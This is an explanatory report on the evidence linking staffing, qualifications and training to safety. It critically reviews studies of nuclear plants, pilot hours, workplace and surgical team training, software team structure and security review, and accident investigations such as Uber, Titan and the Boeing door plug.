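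But the support is weak. With 42 plants, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.25 runs from about −0.06 to 0.52. Olson and colleagues also tested well over a hundred correlations and accepted any with up to a one-in-ten probability of arising by chance. About twice as many passed as chance alone would produce, so roughly half of those may be flukes.

The measure of human error was also questionable. Plants with more shutdowns caused by staff reported fewer other human errors, although the researchers had expected the two to rise together. They could not explain this and left the shutdowns out. They also used the number of qualified supervisors at each plant, not the proportion of supervisors who were qualified. A plant with more graduates may just have had more supervisors, and the extra supervision, rather than the degrees, could have reduced hardware failures.

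Plants with more ranks of management also tended to have more hardware failures, while those with more departments tended to have fewer. Plants with few ranks and few people under each manager had less human error. Olson and colleagues pointed out that this combination is easiest to achieve in a small organisation. They had no data on staff numbers, so they could not tell whether the structure or the size of the workforce mattered.

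Later NRC-funded studies focused on finances and on how plants learned from problems. *Organization and Safety in Nuclear Power Plants*, by Marcus, Nichols and colleagues, linked a plant's safety to the owning utility's finances and to the plant's earlier violations and reported events. Its variables included the plant's age, size, region and reactor supplier, but not its staffing.

In a 1992 draft, *Organizational Factors Influencing Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants*, Nichols, Marcus and colleagues used Poisson regression to predict incidents at 58 plants. They related each plant's record in 1987–88 to its finances, spending and record in earlier years, controlling for reactor type and lifetime electricity output. Past performance was the most consistent predictor. The model predicted about three automatic emergency shutdowns in 1987–88 for a plant that had few in 1985–86, and seven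 or eight for a plant that had 20 to 25.

These researchers' closest measure of staffing was spending on supervision and engineering. Plants that spent more on it in operations later had fewer significant events and safety-system failures, but those that spent more on it in maintenance had more of both. Nichols and colleagues suspected a vicious cycle in which plants with a poor record had to spend more on maintenance. The pattern remained after they adjusted for two years of each plant's earlier incidents, but that record may not capture all of a plant's lasting problems.

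Spending is also a poor measure of staffing, because it rises when a plant raises pay as well as when it hires more people. Nichols and colleagues listed the total number of plant personnel as a possible measure but did not include it in these models.

When they repeated the analysis for 1989–90, plants that devoted a larger share of this spending to operations still had fewer safety-system failures. But many other results changed. For example, plants with more major violations later had higher radiation exposure in the first period but lower exposure in the second. The researchers concluded that individual variables were not reliable predictors, although most of the models as a whole still worked.

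None of these three studies tested whether plants with more staff were safer. Their evidence on qualifications comes from one year of data on 42 plants, collected long before modern computing changed reactor control rooms and the training of their staff.

### The 1,500-hour rule for airline pilots

In February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Congress responded in 2010 with a law that, from 2013, required first officers (co-pilots) to hold the same class of licence as captains. This licence normally requires 1,500 flying hours, whereas first officers had previously needed about 250. Former military pilots can qualify with 750 hours, and graduates of approved aviation degree courses with 1,000, so a degree can replace up to 500 hours of flying.

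Both Colgan pilots had more than 1,500 hours when they crashed, so the accident is not evidence that pilots below the threshold were dangerous. Pilots can also largely choose what kind of flying they do to reach the threshold. They can earn many of the hours by teaching beginners in small aircraft, whereas the NRC's abandoned rule would have required a year at a similar reactor. Teaching may improve judgement and basic flying skills, but it offers little practice in working with another professional pilot in an airliner.

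The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest US pilots' union, claims that the airline fatality rate has fallen 99.8% since the law. But the law also led to new rules on pilots' rest, stall training and airlines' safety management, and aircraft, air-traffic control and accident reporting were changing too. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the flying-hours requirement from the effects of these other changes. The union also has an interest in the requirement, because its members can bargain for better pay when qualified pilots are scarce.

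Fatality rates are also unstable when fatal crashes are rare. In January 2025 a regional jet collided with an army helicopter over Washington, and all 64 people on the jet died. A comparison that ends in 2024 would give a very different result from one that ends a year later. Counting accidents instead of deaths would reduce this problem, because each crash would count equally however many people were on board.

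Critics of the rule sometimes cite a study of 50 accidents between 1991 and 2010, before it took effect, in which only 4% of the first officers had fewer than 1,500 hours. That figure can't show whether these pilots had a higher accident rate unless we also know how much of the flying they did. Their rate would be about twice that of other first officers if they flew on 2% of flights, but about half if they flew on 8%. The estimate would also be imprecise, because 4% of 50 is only two accidents. Even if the 2% figure were known to be correct, the 95% confidence interval for the rate ratio would run from about 0.5 to 8.4.

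The same figure is a reason to doubt that the hours requirement explains much of the fall in deaths. Even if the rule had prevented every accident in the study that involved a first officer with fewer than 1,500 hours, 96% of the accidents would still have happened. The rule could have a larger effect if experience gained before joining an airline makes pilots safer for years afterwards, but showing that would require separate evidence.

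Australian researchers tested this more directly by observing crews on 287 flights, and found no significant difference in technical proficiency between less and more experienced pilots. This is useful evidence about routine work, which makes up nearly all of an airline pilot's job. It is much weaker evidence about emergencies, because 287 normal flights probably included few or none, and a first officer who flies a good approach in fair weather might still react badly to a stall warning. The less experienced pilots had also passed their airlines' selection and training, so the result does not show that any pilot with few hours would do as well.

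The Pilot Source Study, a series of studies by US university researchers, followed new recruits through training at regional airlines and measured outcomes such as extra training sessions and failure to complete the course. Pilots who arrived with more flight hours did not generally do better, and graduates of university aviation courses tended to do well. These results suggest that total hours are a poor guide to how easily someone will learn an airline's aircraft and procedures, but they do not show who is more likely to have an accident.

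Selection may also explain part of the result. A pilot hired with 800 hours may be unusually able, while a pilot with 4,000 hours who applies to a regional airline may have failed to get a job elsewhere. To separate experience from ability, researchers would need to take pilots who had similar test scores before they gained their hours and compare their incidents per flight in airline service.

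## Does training lower incident rates?

The Pilot Source Study measured how well recruits got through an airline's training, not how safely they flew afterwards. Research on safety training often has a similar gap, with clear evidence that people learn from courses and change how they work, but much less clear evidence that fewer people get hurt.

### From the classroom to the accident record

Training studies measure four outcomes. Knowledge is what people can recall or explain, usually measured by a test soon after the course. Behaviour on the job is what they do at work, which researchers either observe or ask about. Recorded incidents are the events an organisation writes down. Harm is injury, illness or death, whether or not anyone records it.

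The effect of a training course can shrink at each step between workers' knowledge and the organisation's incident rate. In a hypothetical example, a course raises the share of workers who know the safe way to do a task from 60% to 90%. Only half of those who know the safe method use it, so its use rises from 30% to 45%. If the method halves the risk, incidents in that task fall by about 9%. If the task accounts for half of the organisation's incidents, the total falls by only about 4%.

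Training could increase the number of recorded incidents even if fewer happen. For example, if a course cuts incidents by about 4% and raises the share that staff report from 50% to 60%, the organisation will record about 15% more incidents. A first-aid course might reduce harm without preventing any incidents.

Knowledge is also much easier to study than harm, because researchers can test every worker but few workers have accidents. Suppose trained workers have a 20% lower incident rate than untrained workers with equal exposure. Under the approximation used earlier, the 95% confidence interval for the rate ratio excludes 1 only once there are about 139 incidents in the trained group and 174 in the untrained group. At 3 incidents per million hours in the untrained group, that requires 58 million hours of work in each group, or roughly 29,000 people per group working full time for a year.

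### Safer behaviour without fewer injuries

*A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2012) found 22 randomised trials published between 1996 and 2007. The trials used different scales, so the reviewers converted the results to standardised mean differences ($d$), the gap between the trained and untrained groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. A positive $d$ means the trained group did better.

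The table shows results from trials that compared training with no training and that the reviewers rated fair or good. The reviewers chose the minimum effects before they saw the combined results.

| Outcome | Trials | Median $d$ | Minimum effect they would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 2 | 2.52 | 1.0 |
| Attitudes and beliefs | 1 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| Behaviour | 6 | 1.09 | 0.4 |
| Health (symptoms, illness and injury) | 5 | −0.04 | 0.15 |

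If behaviour scores follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 1.09 means the average trained worker behaved more safely than about 86% of untrained workers. Robson and colleagues called this strong evidence that training changes behaviour. They judged the evidence on knowledge insufficient only because there were too few trials. There were enough trials on health, but the effects were small and differed in direction.

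Some trials measured both behaviour and harm. In one, Danish farmers received a half-day safety check of their farm and a one-day course that included a meeting with injured farmers. They worked more safely afterwards, but the effect on injuries was only $d$ = 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to 0.31. Even a small $d$ can matter when the outcome is an injury. Under a common conversion, a $d$ of 0.15 corresponds to odds of injury about 24% lower. The upper limit of the farm trial's interval, 0.31, corresponds to odds about 43% lower, so the trial could not rule out a large benefit.

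The negative results all came from two trials of office ergonomics training that asked people about their aches and pains. In the Swedish trial by Eklöf and colleagues, one version of the training led to much safer working habits but worse symptoms. Perhaps people who had just learned about strain injuries noticed their discomfort more. The three trials on other hazards found small benefits, all below the reviewers' minimum.

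### Does hands-on training work better?

An earlier review, published in 2006 by Michael Burke of Tulane University and colleagues, seems more encouraging. According to Robson and colleagues, it covered studies from 1971 to 2003 and grouped courses by how actively people took part. Lectures and videos counted as the least engaging, and simulation, hands-on practice and copying a demonstrated behaviour as the most. Burke's team concluded that more engaging training had a greater effect.

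The two reviews' findings are closer than they seem. Burke's team included non-randomised studies. Among those with a comparison group, the average effect on health was 0.25, and it appeared only with highly engaging training. Robson and colleagues call this effect small, although by the same conversion it corresponds to about 36% lower odds of injury.

Burke's team also compared average results from different sets of studies. If employers who paid for simulators also had better equipment or more willing workers, the simulators would look more effective than they were. Robson and colleagues avoided this problem by using trials that randomly assigned people to more or less engaging courses. The median effect on behaviour was only 0.06 in favour of the more engaging course, but that came from three trials, all of single-session courses.

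Robson and colleagues found little effect on health, even though all five trials behind that result used highly engaging training. The courses may have been too short. One gave supermarket workers 15 minutes' practice with a box cutter. Across the 22 trials, 23 of the 34 courses with a known number of sessions had only one. A much longer programme had a better result. German nursing students who attended seven sessions on skin care over three years had fewer skin problems than students given an information sheet ($d$ = 0.60). This is only one trial, but it suggests that repeating training may matter more than making a single session engaging.

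The effect of training may also depend on how dangerous the work is. Burke (2011), describing a later study of learning and performance, argues that engaging training helps most where hazards are severe, and that most workers who face such hazards do not get it. However, better learning and performance do not necessarily mean fewer injuries. Ten of the 22 trials in Robson and colleagues' review concerned ergonomics, so those trials may provide little evidence about training to prevent explosions or falls.

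### Team training in aviation and surgery

Airlines teach crews to share information, question one another and speak up about danger, an approach called crew resource management. The training is meant to prevent accidents in which someone in the cockpit sees the problem but doesn't mention it, or mentions it and is ignored. Evaluators can observe in a simulator whether crews communicate better. Showing that the training prevents crashes is much harder, because crashes are rare and an airline that trains every crew has no untrained crews for comparison.

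Deaths after surgery are far more common than air crashes. The US Veterans Health Administration adapted crew resource management for its operating theatres and began a national programme in 2006. Each hospital spent two months preparing, then closed its theatres for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge each other over risks and to use a checklist for briefings before each operation and debriefings afterwards. Coaches interviewed staff by telephone four times over the following year.

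*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills et al., 2010) compared 74 hospitals that had received team training with 34 that had not yet received it. The study used records of 182,409 operations and counted deaths from any cause within 30 days.

| | Trained | Not yet trained |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 operations before, risk-adjusted | 17 | 15 |
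| Deaths per 1,000 operations after, risk-adjusted | 14 | 14 |
| Rate ratio, after against before | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.76 to 0.91 | 0.80 to 1.06 |

Deaths fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and 7% in the others. A simple difference-in-differences calculation gives a ratio of 0.82 / 0.93 = 0.88, or about 12% fewer deaths. The interval around that ratio is roughly 0.75 to 1.04, so this comparison alone does not rule out chance.

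Neily and colleagues also matched hospitals on their earlier death and complication rates, size, complexity and location. After matching, the fall in deaths was about 50% greater in the trained hospitals (ratio 1.49, interval 1.10 to 2.07). If deaths in the untrained hospitals still fell by 7%, deaths in the trained hospitals would have fallen by about 10%, a difference of around 0.6 deaths per 1,000 operations.

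### Were the first hospitals readier to improve?

The trained hospitals started with more deaths than the others and ended level with them. They may have had more room to improve, in which case they might have caught up without training. Neily and colleagues also acknowledged that the first hospitals to train may have been the most likely to improve. The health administration had asked regional directors to schedule training partly by how ready their hospitals were. A hospital with keen managers and a cooperative surgical team could therefore have trained early and also reduced deaths in other ways.

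Neily and colleagues replied that the people who scheduled the training had not seen the death rates, that matching had made the two groups similar, and that each hospital served as its own control. They also found that deaths fell by a further 0.5 per 1,000 operations for each quarter a hospital spent in the programme, and by 0.6 for each step up a four-level scale of how widely it used briefings.

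This answers the concern about starting death rates fairly well, but not the one about readiness. None of the matching variables measured readiness, and comparing a hospital with itself does not help if it was already starting to improve. Readier hospitals might also join sooner and hold more briefings, which would produce the same pattern. The briefing scale was based on what staff told interviewers, and nobody audited their answers. Neily and colleagues argued that misreporting would only hide an effect. That is true if the errors are random, but not if improving hospitals also describe their briefings more favourably.

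Another weakness is that the comparison mixes different years. Thirty-two of the trained hospitals joined in 2008, so their change in deaths was measured from 2007 to 2008, while the figures for untrained hospitals covered 2006 to 2007. If surgery became safer everywhere in 2008, training would appear more effective than it was.

The administration needed two years to train everyone anyway, so it could have avoided most of these doubts by drawing lots for the order.

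The study still offers better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, and the proposed mechanism is believable. Staff described learning in briefings that a patient was taking blood thinners or that the right implant was missing. But the programme combined training with compulsory briefings and checklists, so the study cannot show what training alone would achieve. Young-Xu, Neily and Mills (2011), in *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity*, also found reductions in surgical complications, but they used data from the same study, so the same doubts apply.

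### What newer reviews add

*How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?* (Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent review, combined 157 studies from many industries. The average effect of training was 1.18 on learning, 0.61 on the use of that learning at work, 0.20 on organisations' safety and 0.15 on individuals' health and well-being. The effects were again smaller on safety and health than on learning, but here they stayed above zero, a slightly more favourable result than that of the 2012 trials. Training generally had weaker effects when it was meant to protect outsiders rather than employees, which matters for technologies whose accidents would mainly harm passengers, patients or members of the public.

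Other recent estimates are larger but come from weaker evidence. *Impact of personal protective equipment in preventing occupational injuries*, a review from December 2025, pooled six studies and found that untrained workers had 1.81 times the odds of injury (interval 1.41 to 2.32). The review describes this as "approximately two and a half times more likely", which overstates the result. Training may not account for the whole difference, because new recruits may be both less trained and more accident-prone, and employers who provide training may also buy safer machines.

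A February 2026 review on young workers, *Active learning and sector-specific simulations mitigate the first-month injury risk*, cites a French study that followed 755 people. Those who had learned about workplace safety at school had about half the injury rate of the others (rate ratio 0.51). The teaching came before the injuries, but students on different courses may have gone into jobs with different dangers.

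Training is only one of several ways to prevent accidents. Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022), in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, reviewed 100 studies and found that engineering changes, such as guards on machines, prevented more injuries than attempts to change individual behaviour. Engineering changes worked best when nobody had to decide whether to use them. The review rates the evidence on training as insufficient or limited, which is too weak to support its conclusion that training is ineffective without other measures.

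### What an organisation needs to record

To study a course's effects, researchers need to link each person's training dates to the shifts or projects they worked on and to the incidents that occurred during that work. The Veterans study had training dates by quarter but only yearly totals of deaths for each hospital, so it could not compare operations by trained and untrained teams within a hospital.

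The record should also show why people took the training. If managers send teams on a course after an accident, those teams will have worse histories than the others. People who were due to attend but did not should stay in the data, because comparing only those who finished with everyone else can make a course look better than it is.

Courses with the same name can differ in length, method and content, and they change over time. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, the Veterans programme later added practice on a mobile simulator. Researchers couldn't tell which hospitals had the simulator from a record that says only "team training".

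Tests before and after the course show whether people learned anything, and repeating the tests months later shows how much they retained. Observers who do not know who has been trained should check whether people use the skill at work. Robson and colleagues found that trials relied heavily on workers' own reports and often lacked information on whether the training went as planned or anything else changed at the workplace.

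Because skills fade, the same course can look effective or nearly useless depending on when researchers count incidents. Suppose a course cuts a person's incident rate by 40% at first, and the benefit halves every six months. The average reduction is about 22% in the first year and 5% in the second. If the organisation recorded only who had ever taken the course, researchers would find an average reduction of about 14% over the two years. If it also recorded course dates and retested staff, they could see the decline and work out how often people need a refresher.

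## Do the teams that design and build a technology affect its safety?

A design mistake may stay hidden for years, whereas a nurse's or pilot's mistake often does its damage within hours. Software is one of the few products for which researchers can still trace a design mistake to a team, because version-control systems record who changed which file and when. Most studies of software teams count defects or failures, few of which hurt anyone, so their findings are more about reliability than safety.

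### Who worked on Windows Vista

In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) tested whether the way Microsoft organised its engineers predicted failures in Windows Vista. They studied 3,404 binaries (compiled program files) with more than 50 million lines of code in total.

They described each binary with eight measures. Three counted the current engineers who had edited it, the editors who had since left the company, and the total edits. The other five measured how widely the work was spread across the management hierarchy. One, for example, was the lowest level at which a single manager's staff had made at least three-quarters of the edits.

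The researchers fitted a logistic regression to two-thirds of the binaries, then used it to predict which of the rest were prone to failure in the six months after release. They repeated this with 50 random splits of the data, and also built models from five sets of more traditional measures. In the table, precision is the share of binaries flagged by the model that were failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that it flagged.

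| Measures used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of code changed | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of code covered by tests | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organisational model did best on both counts, but one of its eight measures is the number of edits, which is also one of the three measures in the model of code changes. Some of the organisational model's success may therefore reflect how often the code changed rather than anything about the organisation.

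Good predictions also do not show that reorganising the engineers would prevent failures. A complicated binary may need more engineers and fail more often regardless of who works on it. Managers may also assign extra engineers to a binary because it is already failing its tests. The outcome was based on the number of failures rather than the failure rate, so a binary that every customer used had more chances to fail than one that few used.

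None of the eight measures covers credentials or experience. Nagappan and colleagues found that only a third of Vista's engineers had contributed code to Windows XP or Windows Server 2003. A binary carried over from an earlier version had 31 engineers on average, two of whom had worked on it for Windows Server 2003. They published these figures as a baseline for other projects but did not test whether binaries whose engineers had more experience failed less.

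Caglayan, Turhan and colleagues (2015), in *Merits of Organizational Metrics in Defect Prediction*, repeated the Vista study on 1.5 million lines of a commercial database product. Organisational measures again predicted defects better than the amount of code changed, but this time the bugs found before release predicted them better still. The researchers made predictions for single functions rather than whole binaries, and they had to drop the measure of departed engineers because nobody had left. Team organisation seems to help predict defects in both products, but it may not outperform other measures elsewhere as it did in Vista.

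### Owners and occasional contributors

One reason a binary edited by many people might fail is that many of them do not know it well. Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2011), in *Don't Touch My Code!*, tested this idea on Windows Vista and Windows 7. They classed anyone who made less than 5% of the changes to a component as a minor contributor, and measured ownership as the top contributor's share of the changes. If one engineer makes 60 of 100 changes, a second makes 30, a third makes 6 and four others make one each, ownership is 60% and there are four minor contributors.

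In both versions of Windows, these measures were related to faults found before release and to failures afterwards. Components with more minor contributors had more of both, even after the researchers allowed for traditional measures such as code size. Bird and colleagues call minor contributors "low-expertise developers", but the measure captures familiarity with one component rather than general skill, so an engineer with twenty years at Microsoft would count as low-expertise in a component they had edited once.

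Others have since looked for the same pattern in open-source software, where volunteers and employees of different companies can contribute to the same project. The Microsoft team had already reported a weaker link there. In *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality*, Gall, Devanbu and colleagues (2010) found that the link was strongest in Vista, weaker in Eclipse (a programming tool) and weakest in the Firefox browser. They suggested that team size matters more than who owns the code in projects run in a more open-source style.

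Foucault, Falleri and Blanc (2014), in *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, examined seven Java systems and concluded that the Windows finding on code ownership does not generalise. Module size predicted faults better than ownership did, and they reported no relationship between ownership and faults after adjusting for size.

Their figures support a milder conclusion. The number of minor contributors to a package (a group of related files), based on changes since the previous release, was positively correlated with faults in all seven systems, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.77. Adjusting for size reduced the correlations to between 0.13 and 0.47, and three were still statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers treated only correlations above 0.5 as significant, so they counted these weaker ones as no relationship.

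The top contributor's share was a much less dependable indicator of faults. In Equinox, one of the seven systems, a larger share was associated with more faults (a correlation of 0.60) when the researchers counted changes since the previous release, but with fewer faults (−0.49) when they counted changes over the project's whole history. A manager could therefore use the same project to argue for or against giving every module a strong owner.

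*Code Ownership and Software Quality*, a later Microsoft study, points out that managers can rarely reorganise something as large as a binary to give it a clear owner. The study therefore looked at smaller units and, according to *Governing the Commons* (2024), confirmed the link between clear ownership and quality for directories of code. The link is well supported within Microsoft but much less so outside it.

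Open-source projects may differ because experienced maintainers often review an outsider's change before accepting it, so an unfamiliar author can do less damage. Counting only edits would miss this reviewing work. When researchers also counted code reviews, between 13% and 58% of the developers who had looked like minor contributors to a module were reclassified as major ones. Some of them knew the code well from reading other people's changes.

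Unfamiliarity also slows work down. *Governing the Commons* describes a study by Borg and colleagues of 40 commercial code repositories, in which developers who owned little of a low-quality file took 45% longer to make small changes and 93% longer to make large ones. The study measured delay rather than defects, but if a deadline leaves no room for the extra time, developers may skip tests or leave the problem half understood.

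### When developers leave

If local knowledge prevents defects, losing the people who have it should lead to more defects. Audris Mockus tested this in 2010 on a large telephone-switching project at Avaya, a communications company. Recent departures were associated with a higher probability of customer-reported defects, but new arrivals were not. In *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*, a review of Mockus's paper, Aranda (2011) suggests that newcomers may have started with simple tasks. Mockus's measures of organisational change explained over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was, although its technical complexity mattered more.

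Avaya was laying people off and experimenting with outsourcing at the time. The staff who stayed may have been overworked or demoralised, and managers may have made the deepest staff cuts in products they already planned to neglect. Any of these factors could have raised defects even if the departing developers' knowledge was easy to replace.

Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015), in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, applied a similar model to Google's Chrome browser, whose team was growing quickly. After adjusting for the number of developers who shared each directory, they unexpectedly found that both departures and arrivals were associated with fewer defects. Lower expertise was still associated with more defects. People who leave a growing project, unlike those who are laid off, may be moving to a better job after handing over their work.

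A third study found the reverse of the result at Avaya. Foucault, Palyart and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software*, divided the work on five open-source projects according to whether the developer was new, leaving or staying. They measured quality by the number of bug-fixing changes a module later needed, relative to its size. Modules where newcomers to the project had been more active needed more fixes, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in three of the five projects. Work by developers who then left had no clear link to the number of fixes.

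But in four of the five projects, modules where long-standing developers had been more active also needed more fixes. The simplest explanation is that code that changes a lot needs more repairs, whoever changes it. The researchers tried to separate the newcomers' contribution from the size of the module and the number of developers, but the models were too poor to use. They also warn that their data do not show who introduced the bugs.

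These studies differ on whether turnover harms software, but they suggest that a single turnover rate would be a poor predictor of safety. It would count voluntary departures together with dismissals, and developers whose work is documented together with those who are the only person to understand a component.

### Experience and security flaws

Security flaws are more relevant to safety than ordinary bugs are, because an attacker can use them to do harm. Companies often rely on reviewers to find these flaws before release, so it matters whether experienced reviewers find more of them than inexperienced ones do.

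Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and those with more experience were not reliably more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some may have found more by flagging more of the code. With only 30 people, the study could have missed a moderate benefit from experience, but everyone reviewed the same code, so the results were not skewed by experts receiving the hardest cases.

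That problem affects studies of real projects. In Chromium OS, the open-source project behind Google's ChromeOS, reviewers with more reviewing experience were more likely to miss a vulnerability. A more likely reason is that the project sends them the largest and most obscure changes, not that experience makes them worse. In Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, files reviewed by more developers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after adjustment for file size, perhaps because risky files attract more reviewers.

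In a study of 159,254 Chromium code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities discovered after release, files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews of security fixes. This fits the expectation that knowledge helps mainly with the hazards it covers. Years in the job and total reviews completed would not capture this kind of experience.

The instructions managers give reviewers may matter more than which reviewers they choose. In an online experiment with 150 participants, most of whom had at least three years' professional experience, asking people to look for security problems made them about eight times as likely to find the vulnerability. Adding a security checklist made no significant further difference. Two companies with equally qualified reviewers could therefore catch very different numbers of flaws if only one asks its reviewers to look for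 security problems.

None of these results isolates the effect of a security certificate. To do that, researchers would need to give the same code to certified and uncertified reviewers with similar experience, and tell both groups to look for the same kind of problem.

### Teams that use AI coding tools

AI coding tools change who writes software and how much of it others have to check. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied open-source projects after the introduction of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code. Output rose, mainly among less experienced contributors, but the code needed more rework. The core developers, who knew the projects best, reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own. Even if nobody leaves a team, each change gets less attention when the amount of code grows faster than the number of people able to check it.

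In 2025, Google's DORA survey of software professionals found that those who used AI more tended to release software faster, but also tended to have more of their changes fail or need urgent repair. The data are self-reported, and AI may not be the cause, because teams under pressure to release quickly may both adopt AI and skip tests.

Neither study measured harm, and both cover a period when people still wrote or closely edited most code. As AI agents write more of it, the number of edits credited to an engineer will be a weaker measure of how well that engineer understands the code. Someone who approves fifty agent-written changes to a component would look like its owner under the measures used for Windows, but might know it no better than an occasional contributor.

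### Three official investigations

Accident investigators can examine details that version-control systems rarely record, such as who was on duty, what training they had and whether anyone could overrule a manager. Investigators commented on staff in the Uber, OceanGate and Boeing cases, but differed in how far they blamed staffing for the accidents.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but had been looking at her phone. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

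The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reported in 2019 that this decision had increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard against inattention. Managers could review video of operators after a trip but rarely did. The self-driving unit had no separate safety division or dedicated safety manager.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The lack of a safety division and of a second operator was therefore part of the NTSB's explanation, but its statement of the cause names neither.

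The *Titan* submersible imploded in June 2023 on its way to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing all five people on board. OceanGate had both designed and operated the vessel, whose hull was made largely of carbon fibre. In 2018 the company had dismissed its director of marine operations after he reported safety problems with an earlier version of the vessel. During a dive in 2022, people on board the later version heard a loud bang, and sensor readings from the hull changed afterwards, but the company did not investigate properly.

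The US Coast Guard's investigation board reported in August 2025 that the main contributing factors to the disaster were inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection. It also cited a toxic workplace culture in which dismissals and threats of dismissal discouraged staff from raising concerns. By 2023 the company had too few experienced employees and no outside oversight, which the board concluded had allowed the chief executive to ignore inspections, data and maintenance. The board therefore linked the loss of experienced staff to the disaster because it removed a check on the chief executive, rather than because a particular task was left undone.

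In January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737-9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug months earlier so that others could repair rivets, and nobody had put back the four bolts that held it in place. The workers who opened it had not created the record that Boeing required whenever staff removed a part, so quality inspectors had no prompt to check the bolts.

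The NTSB found in 2025 that only one of the 24 people on the factory's door team had ever opened such a plug, and that person was on holiday when the team opened this one. It also criticised Boeing's on-the-job training as poorly structured and documented. The NTSB blamed preparation more directly than the other two investigations did, citing Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight to its manufacturing staff in its statement of probable cause. It did not say that the team was too small, and a headcount would not have revealed that one absence left nobody with experience of the task.

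### Cases chosen because something went wrong

Investigators examined the three organisations because of their accidents. Other companies may have tested self-driving cars with one operator, or built aircraft with equally inexperienced teams, and had no accident, but no one investigated their staffing in similar detail. Researchers call this selection on the outcome. Because of it, the three cases cannot show whether weak staffing makes an accident more likely.

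Suppose investigators examine three companies that had accidents and find that none had a dedicated safety manager. If 80% of comparable companies also lack one, three picked at random would all lack one about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The finding would be striking only if most comparable companies had a safety manager, and accident reports seldom include the share that do.

Investigators also work with hindsight. Almost any organisation has gaps in its training and people who complained, and these look more important after a disaster than before. The NTSB and the Coast Guard had access to witnesses and internal documents, so their account of each accident is much more reliable than a journalist's, but that access did not give them a comparison group.

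The cases can show how staffing led to harm at least once. In the Boeing case, investigators could trace each step from a team that did not know the procedure, to a missing record, to an inspection that never took place, to an aircraft flying without four bolts. Boeing had a written procedure, so the case shows that experience can matter even where such procedures exist. It also suggests that researchers should measure things like how many people on each shift have done a given task before.

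Without relying on accident data, researchers could use Uber's records of miles driven and near misses to check whether the rate of near misses rose after the company changed from two operators to one. Uber made the change on a known date and continued its tests, so they could compare the rates before and after. The comparison would need care because Uber had also given operators a new interface that simplified monitoring, and a lone operator may report fewer near misses than two people who can see each other's mistakes.

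## How far can recorded incidents be trusted as a measure of safety?

An incident enters the record only if it happens, someone notices it and someone reports it. Staff affect all three steps. Experienced staff may prevent an incident or recognise one that a beginner would overlook, and their managers may encourage or discourage reporting. If staff notice 75% of incidents and report 80% of those, the detection rate (the share of incidents noticed and reported) is 60%.

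Suppose two labs do the same amount of equally dangerous work, but staff at lab A record a larger share of their incidents.

| | Lab A | Lab B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 15 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Recorded incidents | 12 | 8 | 1.5 |

Lab A is safer, but its record makes it look 1.5 times as dangerous. The ratio of the labs' recorded incident rates is the ratio of their true rates multiplied by the ratio of their detection rates.

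Collecting more data would make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer. With 12 and 8 recorded incidents, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.6 to 3.7, which includes the true value of 0.75. With ten times as many incidents at both labs, the interval would run from about 1.1 to 2.0, which excludes the true value.

The same thing can happen within one organisation, as in the earlier example of a training course that reduced incidents but led staff to report more of them. In a Poisson model of recorded incidents, the staffing coefficient combines the effect of staffing on how often incidents occur with its effect on how often they are detected.

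### Better-led teams with more recorded errors

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected well-led hospital teams to make fewer drug errors. She studied eight units in two teaching hospitals, where trained investigators spent six months looking for errors that had harmed patients or could have. They read patients' charts, visited the units daily and collected confidential written reports. Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient-days across the units.

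Units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors (a correlation of 0.74). The link became slightly stronger after adjustment for how ill patients were, so sicker patients did not explain it. Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report their mistakes.

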